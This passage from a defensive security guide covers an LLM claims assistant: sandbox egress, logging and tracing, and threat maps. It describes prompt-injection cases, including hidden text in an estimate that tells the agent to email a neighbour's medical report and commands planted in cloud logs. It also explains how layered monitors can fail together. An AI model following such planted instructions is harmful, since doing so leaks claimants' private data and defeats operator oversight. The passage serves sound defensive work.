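Those 12 servers aren't necessarily vulnerable. One repeated an invalid argument in its error message, which might be harmless. Another returned an environment variable, which would be serious if the variable contained a real key. The operator has to decide whether each result fits the server's purpose, since a file reader, for example, is supposed to return file contents. The 21 servers that returned no marker may still be vulnerable, because the tool avoided calls that looked destructive and could not test tasks that needed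 a login or several steps.

In the deeper test, four servers showed signs of network activity although SandScope had found no network ability in their descriptions. The descriptions may have been incomplete, or SandScope may have misclassified them, but an operator could still use such mismatches to decide which servers to inspect by hand. SandScope can reveal unexpected network activity, which AgentBound can block.

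### Services that several sandboxes share

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July 2026, a shared service that the company's test sandboxes were allowed to use became a path to the internet. In four test incidents that Anthropic disclosed the same year, a misconfiguration left a supposed simulation connected to the internet.

Shared services therefore belong inside the boundary that the operator checks. A sandbox that can't open a website but can use another program to fetch one has internet access in practice. If two sandboxes can write to the same store, they can exchange data even with no direct connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws the same lesson from OpenAI's incident and recommends that designers include indirect paths when they enforce permissions. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop a single compromised workload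 or supporting service from opening a route to the internet by itself.

The claims assistant's private package registry is a service of this kind. The operator should let sandboxes download approved packages from it but not upload anything or make it fetch new ones. A separate program, which sandboxes can't reach, can add packages after someone approves them. The registry's machine then needs no internet connection, so an attacker who took it over would not gain a route to the internet. The same review should cover name servers, caches, log collectors and the cloud's metadata service.

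A setting or prompt may describe a sandbox as offline when a misconfigured network still gives it outside access, so the actual connections should be tested. Before each job, the orchestrating program can have the new sandbox try to reach an outside address and look up an outside domain name, both under the operator's control. If either attempt succeeds, the program should destroy the sandbox before the model's code runs.

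## Logs and traces: what they record, miss and leak

The orchestrating program should also log the result of each sandbox test. If a claimant's medical report turns up on a stranger's website months later, an investigator will want to know whether the sandbox was offline when it processed the claim. The sandbox will no longer exist by then, so the investigator will have to rely on the logs.

### What one request leaves behind

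The burst-pipe request produces at least six kinds of record, which several different programs write.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | The adjuster's identity, the time and the size of the request | Everything the model did afterwards |
| Prompt and response | The whole context window, including the hidden paragraph in the estimate, and the model's reply | Whether any tool acted on the reply |
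| Retrieval log | The question, the passages returned and their scores | Whether a passage changed the answer |
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and its result | What led the model to make the call |
| Cloud audit event | The account that opened a file in object storage | The adjuster on whose behalf it did so |
| Sandbox activity | Programs run, files opened and connections attempted | The document that influenced the code |

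An investigator has to join these records. Matching them by time doesn't work well when forty adjusters are busy at once and a single request can cause a dozen tool calls, so every record needs some fields in common. For an email that the reference monitor refused to send, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T12:00:41Z",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
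  "user": "adjuster-17",
  "agent": "claims-assistant",
  "tenant": "insurer-A",
  "tool": "email.send",
  "tool_version": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "data_sources": ["policy-88213", "upload-5507"],
  "policy_decision": "refused: recipient not on file"
}
```

The tool version is the fingerprint the operator saved when it pinned the tool. Without it, the log would show the tool's name but not which description the model read that day. The data sources are the documents in the context window at the time of the call, and the investigator can use them to find the plumber's estimate (`upload-5507`). Refusals belong in the log because several in a row may be an attacker's early attempts.

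The NSA recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An investigator can use the hash to check that a stored copy of the result matches what the tool returned, even though the log doesn't contain the result.

### How a trace follows a request

A trace records one request's path through several programs. It consists of spans. Each span covers one timed step and contains the identifier of the step that caused it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree. Many companies collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard with its own software libraries.

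The July 2026 MCP specification documents how a trace continues through a tool call. The client adds a `traceparent` value to the request's metadata:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier and a flag that normally means the caller is recording this trace. The claims server creates its own span under the caller's and passes the same trace identifier to the database. Two optional keys, `tracestate` and `baggage`, can carry more information.

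Several MCP libraries already worked this way. The Model Context Protocol fixed the key names because a library that added its own prefix would break the connection between one program's records and the next. With shared names, a trace can start in the host and follow a call through the client, the MCP server and whatever that server calls.

The weather supplier's server can ignore a trace identifier, and a malicious program can copy one from another request, so matching identifiers don't prove that two records belong together. A developer might also put the adjuster's name or the claim number in the `baggage` value, so the operator should remove that value from requests to outside suppliers.

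Traces also make poor audit logs if the operator saves only a sample of them to reduce costs, as many companies do. At a sampling rate of 10%, about nine out of ten harmful calls would be missing from the saved traces. Sampling is acceptable for finding slow databases, but for auditing the operator needs a separate record of every tool call.

### The end of MCP's own logging feature

The July specification deprecated MCP's logging feature, which lets a server send the client messages about its work. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* argues that established tools do the job better and that the feature burdened every client and server for little benefit. The recommended replacements are standard error, the usual output channel for diagnostic messages, for local servers and OpenTelemetry for structured records. The feature will keep working until at least 28 July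 2027.

Until then, the feature is easy to leave off by accident. Under the new rules, a client has to request a level of detail with each call, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, a request without one receives no log messages.

The change makes it easier to collect records from many servers in one place, but it doesn't make those records more trustworthy. A dishonest weather service can leave an event out of its OpenTelemetry data as easily as out of its MCP messages.

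### Missing events and missing names

In May 2026, the NSA reported that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, though it gave no figure. It blamed the specification for giving basic guidance and leaving developers to decide what an audit log should contain. The version of the specification released that July standardised the trace fields but still doesn't require servers to keep an audit log.

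Software defaults can also leave gaps in the logs. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) describes the tracing added to MCP's official Python library in March. Every installation includes the tracing code, but it records nothing until the user sets up OpenTelemetry. Similarly, cloud providers typically log changes to storage settings by default, but customers often have to turn on logging for individual file reads. An operator could therefore know who changed the permissions on the upload folder but not who opened the medical report.

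Even a fully configured trace may omit the most important text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the model's name and the number of tokens, but makes prompts, replies and system instructions optional because they may contain personal or other sensitive data. It also advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. The conventions still have "Development" status, so field names may change, and an operator searching old logs by field name after an upgrade could miss records.

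With a shared service account, the claims database's log lists every query from both insurers under "claims-assistant", so it doesn't show which user was responsible. The exchanged tokens described earlier would add the adjuster's name to the log but not what prompted the query, so the tool-call record also needs the list of data sources.

Records are least reliable when a program writes them about its own actions. Code in a sandbox can upload the estimate and then write "no network connections" to a log file. The operator should take the sandbox's network records from the proxy or the host, which the code can't alter unless it escapes the sandbox.

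Gaps in logging have let attackers' actions go unrecorded in real systems, so the operator's first task is to find these gaps before an attacker does. The operator can send a harmless test request that uses every tool, then check that each expected record arrived with the right user, tenant and trace identifier.

### Private text in a second store

Logging full prompts would fill some of these gaps, but it would also copy claimants' data into a store that different people can read. Only A's staff working on the burst-pipe claim may open the medical report in object storage. If the log contains the whole context window, the operator's support engineers and any outside company that hosts the logs can read the report too.

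Vyro AI, which makes chat and image-generation apps, left such a store open to the internet. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) reports that a researcher found a log database with no password, containing 116 GB of live user logs from three apps. It held two to seven days of records from both the live service and the development systems. According to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*, the logs contained users' prompts and bearer tokens. A bearer token works for anyone who has it, so a stranger with a valid one might have been able to use someone else's account. Keeping only a few days of logs meant fewer old prompts were at risk, but recent tokens are the most likely to still work.

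In 2026, Cybernews, which had also investigated Vyro AI, found an open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that a criminal accessed the bucket.

An operator that sends prompts to an outside model also depends on the security of that provider's logs. The researcher HD Moore tested this for the security company Dragos by sending about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a different fake secret, such as a key to an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider, so any later use of the secret identified the provider that had leaked it. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that attackers had breached three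 providers without the companies' knowledge, and that some resellers of model access logged prompts and ignored privacy settings. The claims assistant's operator could test its own log store the same way, by putting fake credentials in test prompts and watching for attempts to use them.

Conversations can also leak from the adjuster's browser, through analytics scripts that record how people use a website. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) examined the web interfaces of 42 chat platforms, including ones for health and legal advice, and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. A title alone can reveal a lot, because the service usually writes it to summarize the conversation. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez et al., 2026) studied nine prominent services and found that some published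 conversations at links with no access control, so a tracker that received the link could read the whole conversation. The operator can prevent these leaks by keeping third-party scripts off the pages where adjusters work.

### Instructions inside log entries

Logs contain text that outsiders wrote. A web server's log, for example, records parts of each request exactly as the sender wrote them. This did little harm while only people read the logs, but many companies now ask an AI assistant to summarise them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of assistants that help security teams, points out that security logs are especially exposed because part of their purpose is to record what attackers send.

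Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, had one such flaw. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) explains that an outsider could place instructions in a customer's logs by sending a web request. When the customer later asked the assistant about those logs, the assistant could follow the instructions and show a phishing link in its summary. The customer could see the planted text only by opening the full log entry. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it.

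Google's fix stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links. This removed the easiest way to exploit the flaw, but planted text still passed from the log into the model's context window. Tenable had also warned that an attacker might use the assistant's connections to other services, and changing how links appear does not prevent that. The design's safety therefore depended on what the assistant could do after reading an entry.

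The danger grows when the assistant can also repair systems. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents on cloud logs containing planted commands. Agents told to fix problems ran the planted commands in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model. Telling them not to carry out fixes reduced the rate to zero for most models, but one still ran 30% of the commands. Filters from three cloud providers detected the planted text by itself but largely missed it inside log entries.

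Companies and researchers don't always agree on how serious these flaws are. Noma Security found one in the AI features of Grafana, a program for viewing logs and other data. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use the flaw to steal data without user interaction. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* includes Grafana Labs' reply that a user would have had to keep directing the assistant to follow the planted instructions, despite warnings. Grafana Labs patched the flaw.

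Even if the hidden paragraph in the estimate has no effect on the claims assistant during the adjuster's session, it could still reach a support engineer's assistant through the prompt log. The engineer's assistant might have access to both insurers' systems. While it reads logs, it should have no tool that can change a system or contact an outsider, and the engineer should run any repair separately.

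### What a record can prove

An attacker who takes over part of the system may try to alter the logs afterwards. One way the operator can make this difficult is to have the reference monitor in front of the email tool write the log entry itself, before it releases the message. If the monitor can't write the entry, it should refuse the call. It should add a second entry when the tool returns a result, so that an approval with no result indicates a call that failed or stopped halfway.

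The monitor then sends its entries to append-only storage, where its account can add records but not change or delete them. The operator should give control of that storage to someone who doesn't run the assistant, because an administrator who controls both can remove the restriction.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry r gets a fingerprint h that also depends on the previous fingerprint, much like the block identifiers in the KV cache:

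hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one change. But that person could recompute the rest of the chain, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To guard against this, the operator has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to somebody outside its control, such as an insurer. If the insurer receives one every hour, it can detect changes to entries logged before the last fingerprint it received, but not to entries logged since then.

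A chain cannot reveal an event that was never recorded in it, so the operator also needs to compare records from independent systems. Suppose the monitor approved 41 emails on Friday and the mail provider accepted 42. Either one message bypassed the monitor or the email tool sent one twice. The operator should match individual message identifiers, because one missing message and one extra would leave the totals equal.

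| Measure | What it proves | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Record at the reference monitor | The monitor made this decision about this call | That every call went through the monitor |
| Append-only storage | The monitor's account didn't change the entry after storing it | That the entry was true, or that the storage administrator is honest |
| Hash chain with outside copies | Nobody changed, removed or inserted entries before the last copied fingerprint | That the log was complete to begin with |
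| Comparison of independent records | The two systems agree about which actions happened | That anyone authorised those actions |

These conclusions hold only if their assumptions are true. For instance, if the monitor and the email tool run under one administrator account, an attacker who takes over that account can make both logs match.

### How much text to keep

The case for recording everything is strongest with indirect injection. In the burst-pipe logs, the prompt includes the hidden paragraph, which is the evidence that the instruction came from someone other than the adjuster. An operator that saved only tool names and times would see only the adjuster's involvement and might blame an innocent employee.

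But official advice conflicts on how much detail to log. The NSA wants exact parameters, while the logging chapter of Model Context Protocol (2026) prohibits credentials and personal information in log messages. An email tool's parameters include the claimant's address. An operator can follow both if it reads MCP's rule as covering only the messages that servers send to clients, and keeps the exact parameters in a separate audit store with few readers. Credentials should stay out of both the messages and the audit store, because an investigator needs to know which key an agent used but doesn't need the key itself.

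The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data in logs longer than they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with some exceptions, such as data needed for a legal claim. The EU's AI Act, however, sets a minimum retention period of six months for automatically generated logs from systems it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so an assistant for burst pipes probably falls outside it.

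Deletion seems incompatible with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The operator can avoid the conflict by storing the private text elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the chained entry:

c = H(s, text)

The value s is a long random number stored with the text. Without it, someone could guess a short text, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint. When A has to erase a claimant's data, the operator deletes the text and s. The chain still verifies, and the fingerprint no longer helps anyone recover the text. The other fields in the entry may still identify the claimant, so they need a deletion date too. Keeping a separate chain for each month lets the operator discard old entries without breaking newer ones.

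It would be reasonable to keep the claims assistant's tool-call records for as long as someone might dispute a claim, and the full prompts for perhaps 30 days, in a separate store for each insurer. An open investigation would suspend deletion for the claims involved. However, if an attack goes unnoticed for months, the relevant prompts may be deleted before an investigation begins. If the plumber's estimate put a false account number in the assistant's memory in March and an adjuster sent money to that account in July, the March prompt would already have been deleted. The investigator would have to rely on the memory's provenance record and on the original estimate, if A still had it.

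## Which threats cross which boundaries

The table lists the check needed at each of the claims assistant's eight boundaries and who is responsible for running it. Someone investigating a leaked medical report can use it to find which check should have stopped the leak. The application builder is the assistant's operator, and a tool owner is whoever runs an MCP server. The operator runs the server for the claims database, so it is also that tool's owner, while an outside supplier owns the weather tool.

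| Boundary | What normally passes | Threats that can pass with it | Check that belongs there | Who operates the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to gateway | Login tokens and requests | Stolen logins, direct injection, excessive use | Verify the token and the adjuster's role; limit requests | Application builder |
| Outside content to context window | Uploads, web pages, tool results, tool descriptions | Indirect injection, tool poisoning | Keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses tools, or reduce that model's permissions while it reads | Application builder |
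| Store to retrieval | Passages and saved memories | Poisoned passages and memories, the other insurer's data, outdated permissions | Filter by the insurer and claim in the verified login; restrict who can write | Application builder, using the cloud provider's access controls |
| Model server to GPU host | Prompts, cached keys and values, model files | Timing leaks, leftover data, flipped bits, container escape, tampered model files | Separate caches and virtual machines; erased GPU memory; verified model files | Cloud provider for the hardware; application builder for the caches and model files |
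| Model to tool | Tool names and arguments | Tool misuse, hallucinated identifiers and parameters | Compare each call with a policy; match the token to the record | Application builder for the policy; tool owner for the record |
| Tool to internal network | Requests for web pages | Server-side request forgery | Check the final address; remove routes to internal services | Tool owner for the address; application builder for the routes |
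| Sandbox to host | Code, files, packages, name lookups | Escape, malicious packages, theft through permitted connections | Isolate the code; block outbound traffic unless the task needs it | Cloud provider for the isolation; application builder for the openings |
| Every part to the logs | Prompts, tool calls, identities | Leaked private text, planted instructions, missing or altered entries | Restrict readers; write entries at the reference monitor; store them where nobody can edit them | Application builder; cloud provider and tool owner for their own records |

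Injected text enters with outside content or a stored passage. It usually does serious harm only when the model calls a tool, so the operator has several chances to stop it before then. A hallucinated claim number starts inside the model, so no check on incoming text can catch it. The first boundary it reaches is between the model and the tool.

### Who operates the checks

The operator has work to do at every boundary because only the operator knows which insurer, adjuster and claim a request belongs to. The cloud provider can keep its customers apart, but A and B share the operator's account, so the provider sees them as one customer. Dehghantanha similarly puts operators in charge of the schemas, sandboxes, retrieval and policies that connect a model to everything else. The survey advises them to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

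Mistakes are especially likely where two parties each run half of a check. For example, AWS and its customers had different expectations about name lookups in the AgentCore sandbox, and the developers of a tool and its host may each expect the other to vet a web address. The operator should therefore agree in writing which party runs each half, then test the result, for instance by asking the web-page tool for an internal address and confirming that the request fails. The operator can't test who has physical access to the cloud provider's servers, so it relies on the provider's contract and outside audits for that.

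### Four published maps

Chen and colleagues place their seven boundaries between user and agent, content and agent, planning and execution, agent and tool, runtime and host, memory and future sessions, and the supply chain and the organisation. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which is published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. MAESTRO sorts threats into seven layers, from the foundation model up to the market where agents deal with users and one another.

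The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks. OWASP (2026) updated its top ten for language model applications in August. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate list for agents that includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity abuse and memory poisoning.

| Map | GPUs | Logs | Hallucination |
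|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Excludes hardware side channels | A control for operators, with no boundary of their own | Excluded unless it affects security |
| Huang, MAESTRO | Covers containers and cloud infrastructure, but lists no GPU threats | A full layer for evaluation and monitoring | No entry |
| OWASP, language models | No category | No category; a leak would count as sensitive information disclosure | Part of "misinformation", in seventh place |
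| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, agents | No category | No category | No category, though it can start a cascading failure |

A guide to agent software can reasonably leave out GPUs, since most companies rent their hardware. But an operator who relied on these maps might never check whether A and B share a key-value cache, a setting the operator can control.

MAESTRO covers logs best. Huang lists private data leaking through monitoring dashboards, attackers feeding false data to monitoring systems, and agents that avoid triggering alerts. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expanded the framework to ten layers in three domains and opened it for peer review. Monitoring and identity now span the other layers, which suits a system like the claims assistant, where every part writes to the logs.

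OWASP gives hallucination the most attention in its list for language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the misinformation entry covers false output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent's action. The entry rose from ninth place to seventh, and OWASP counts it among the top threats by number of incidents. In the list for agents, hallucination matters mainly as a cause of other failures. The security company Adversa AI lists it as one possible cause of a cascading failure, in which an error spreads from agent to agent. If the claims assistant closed claim 482913 by mistake without involving a second agent, the entry for cascading failures wouldn't cover it.

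The published maps also include boundaries missing from the claims assistant's eight. Those eight follow a single request, so none of them covers the arrival of a model file or MCP server that the operator installed months earlier. Chen and colleagues include a boundary for this, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks fourth. Chen and colleagues also separate memory from future sessions, which highlights the delay between saving a false account number and sending a payment to it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include a boundary for messages between agents, which an operator would need if it added a second agent.

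### Layers, rankings and research attention

A layer identifies a part of the system, but not necessarily where an engineer should put a check. Huang lists tool misuse in MAESTRO's top layer, the agent ecosystem, and mentions prompt injection only as a threat to one type of conversational agent. A year later, *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) put prompt injection in the foundation model layer and the tools' effects in the infrastructure layer. Both arrangements are defensible, but two engineers could file the same attack under different layers and each expect the other to handle it.

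Leath and Huang show why the connections between layers matter. They built MAESTRO into TITO, a program that scans source code for threats, and ran it on a representative agent with five tools, including a command shell and a database. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats. Four of the threats were of medium severity and involved data moving from one part to another without a check. Each looked minor alone, but together they meant that nothing validated a user's text on its way to the database.

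They also report that every agent with tool access they scanned had critical findings, which they attribute to the architecture rather than careless programming. TITO is their own product, and although it can find a path an attacker might take, it doesn't show that the attack would succeed. It analyzes only the model, data and framework layers in depth, because source code reveals little about a running system's infrastructure or monitoring. An operator could still use it to compare two versions of the code and report only the new threats. If a developer gave the claims assistant a payment tool, the operator would see which new threats the tool introduced before releasing the update.

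OWASP's rankings are harder to interpret. Prompt injection came first for the third time because practitioners put it there, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the incident count would also be low if injection were rarer than practitioners believe, or if victims failed to recognise it because their logs showed only ordinary tool calls.

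Excessive agency, or giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. In a comment OWASP published with the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. The operator can reduce it without knowing how common injection is. Removing the assistant's right to open every claim limits the harm from its own mistakes as well as from injection.

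Research attention is uneven too. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 dealt with content reaching the agent and only two with registries and the supply chain. Of the 12 defence systems, 11 at least partly addressed tool calls, but none protected the integrity of the agent's memory. None of the ten benchmarks measured how long a system takes to recover from an attack. The review ended in March 2026, before some of the memory tests described earlier, so the gap has probably narrowed.

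### The 284 attacks in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le and colleagues counted the attacks and defences described in sources published up to July 2026. They screened 186 sources and kept 98, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports, from which they extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 defences. They counted two attacks separately only if they worked differently, for example because the attacker needed different access or planted the text in a different place. Attacks that differed only in wording or target model counted as one.

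The team then recorded 660 links, each connecting one safeguard to one attack that it addressed according to a source. One link connected a filter based on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to poisoned tool descriptions. Researchers had tested the filter against this attack, and the team rated its protection as limited.

| Evidence for the link | Number | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, strong protection | 32 | 4.8% |
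| Tested, partial protection | 107 | 16.2% |
| Tested, limited protection | 139 | 21.1% |
| Not tested against that attack | 382 | 57.9% |

Researchers had directly assessed 278 links, and only 32 showed strong protection. The untested safeguards may work well, but an operator has no direct evidence that they do. The collection also has far more safeguards for preventing attacks (247) and detecting them (141) than for correcting a compromised system (14) or for wider recovery, such as revoking credentials and notifying people affected (2).

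Truong-Le and colleagues also recorded where each attacker planted something and what later activated it. Planting and activation were often separate events in different parts of the system. Of the 34 attacks on memory and document stores, 31 took effect only when the agent retrieved the planted text. In 33 attacks, the text sat in a tool's description or schema until the model selected or called the tool. Of the 57 ordinary prompt injection attacks, 52 took effect as soon as the agent processed the attacker's text.

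Because of the delay, a scan can't establish that a stored passage will stay harmless. An operator might scan an estimate when the assistant has no email tool, and a reviewer might decide that an odd instruction in it to send a file is harmless. If the operator later adds email, the unchanged passage becomes dangerous. The operator therefore needs to repeat the check when the retriever returns the passage, and above all when the model tries to act on it.

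The review covers only malicious attacks, so it leaves out ordinary model errors and hallucinations. Slopsquatting, in which attackers register package names that models hallucinate, would fit its criteria, but a model closing the wrong claim by mistake would not. Its figures therefore don't measure how well any safeguard protects against a model's own errors.

The totals depend partly on judgement. Two coders produced 280 and 251 attack records before resolving their differences, and only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared in both sets. Another team might well have reached a total other than 284. Truong-Le and colleagues also warn that their frequencies show what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen. The count is most useful for finding missing tests, and many are missing even if the exact numbers are wrong.

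### One attack from upload to log

Suppose the hidden paragraph in the plumber's estimate contains an instruction to find a neighbour's medical report and email it to an outside address. The neighbour is also insured by A. The attack would cross the claims assistant's boundaries in this order:

1. On Monday, the claimant uploads the PDF. The first check that could stop the attack is in the ingestion program, which could turn each page into an image and read the text from that. White type on a white page would then disappear. If the attacker uses ordinary type among the terms and conditions, the check fails, but the file still has a label with its claim number and uploader.
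2. The ingestion program puts the paragraph in the index. A filter by claim keeps it out of answers about other claims. It doesn't stop this attack, because the adjuster will ask about this very claim. Without the filter, the paragraph could reach any adjuster at A.
3. On Thursday, the adjuster asks what is missing from the estimate, and the paragraph enters the context window. If a separate model without tools reads the uploads, the planning model never sees the instruction. If one model does both jobs, the operator is relying on that model's training to resist it.
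4. The model requests the neighbour's record. A token tied to the adjuster's open claim makes the claims server refuse, and the attack ends before any of the neighbour's data reaches the model. With a token for all of A's claims, the server returns the medical report.
5. The model tries to email the report. The reference monitor finds that the recipient is not the claimant on file and blocks the message. Without that rule, the report leaves the system and nobody can recall it.
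6. The monitor logs the refusal and lists the estimate among the data sources. The entry can't stop the attack, but it can lead an investigator to the file. If nobody reads it, the paragraph stays in the index, and the next question about the claim may set off another attempt.

The image check runs earliest, but the attacker can defeat it by changing the typeface. The token is more dependable because the claims server never reads the paragraph. The recipient rule is also dependable but covers less. A dishonest claimant could write an instruction to attach the neighbour's report to the claimant's own letter. The recipient would then be correct, so the system would need a rule about who may read the attachment.

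The operator also has to clean up after blocking the email. Dehghantanha classifies attacks partly by where they persist. An injected prompt lasts for a session, but a poisoned passage stays in the index and a false memory stays in the memory store. The operator therefore has to remove the estimate's passages and anything the assistant saved after reading them. If the model obtained a credential during the attack, the operator must revoke it too.

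Chen and colleagues recommend looking for the decisions that made an attack possible. In their example, a hidden instruction in a bug report led an agent to steal a programmer's cloud credentials. Calling this "indirect prompt injection" is accurate, but it mostly suggests better filters as the fix. They find three other failures: nobody had limited the agent to the project's files, nobody had checked the origin of its tool server, and the logs didn't connect reading the credentials with the request that sent them out. In the claims assistant, the corresponding mistake would be choosing a token that covers all of A's claims, which the operator would have done long before the claimant uploaded anything.

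### When several checks fail together

Security engineers often recommend several layers of checks because one layer may catch what another misses. Extra layers help less when they miss the same attacks.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an average of one attack in 1,000 would get through. But if all three miss the same attacks, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third checks add nothing. The combined rate can't be higher than 10%, because an attack has to pass every check to succeed.

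A small overlap is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 attacks use a trick that defeats all three checks. Each check also misses 90 of the other 990, so its own rate is still 10%. If the failures among those 990 are independent, the number that pass all three checks is:

990 × (90/990)³ ≈ 0.7

Adding the 10 shared failures gives about 11 successful attacks, or 1.1%. That is roughly 11 times the estimate for independent checks, but testing each check separately would not reveal the difference.

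Checks that work in similar ways are likely to miss the same things. The operator might scan uploads with a classifier, train the main model to resist injection and have another model review each tool call. All three interpret language, so an instruction that reads like a normal office procedure may get past each of them. Attackers who can test their text against the whole system will look for wording that gets past them all. Hallucinations can also get past several checks at once, as the mistaken claim number 482913 did.

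The operator can measure the overlap by running the same attacks against all the checks and counting those that pass every one. Each attack should continue through the remaining checks even after one catches it. Otherwise the later checks receive only the attacks that the first check missed, and the operator can't tell how they would perform if the first check were switched off or broken.

Checks that rely on different information are less likely to fail together. The claim-bound token depends on which claim the adjuster opened, and the recipient rule depends on the address in A's records, so the plumber's wording directly affects neither. They could still share a weakness if the assistant were allowed to update A's records from uploaded documents. An attacker could then use one estimate to replace the claimant's address with their own and a second to request the email, and the recipient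 rule would approve it.
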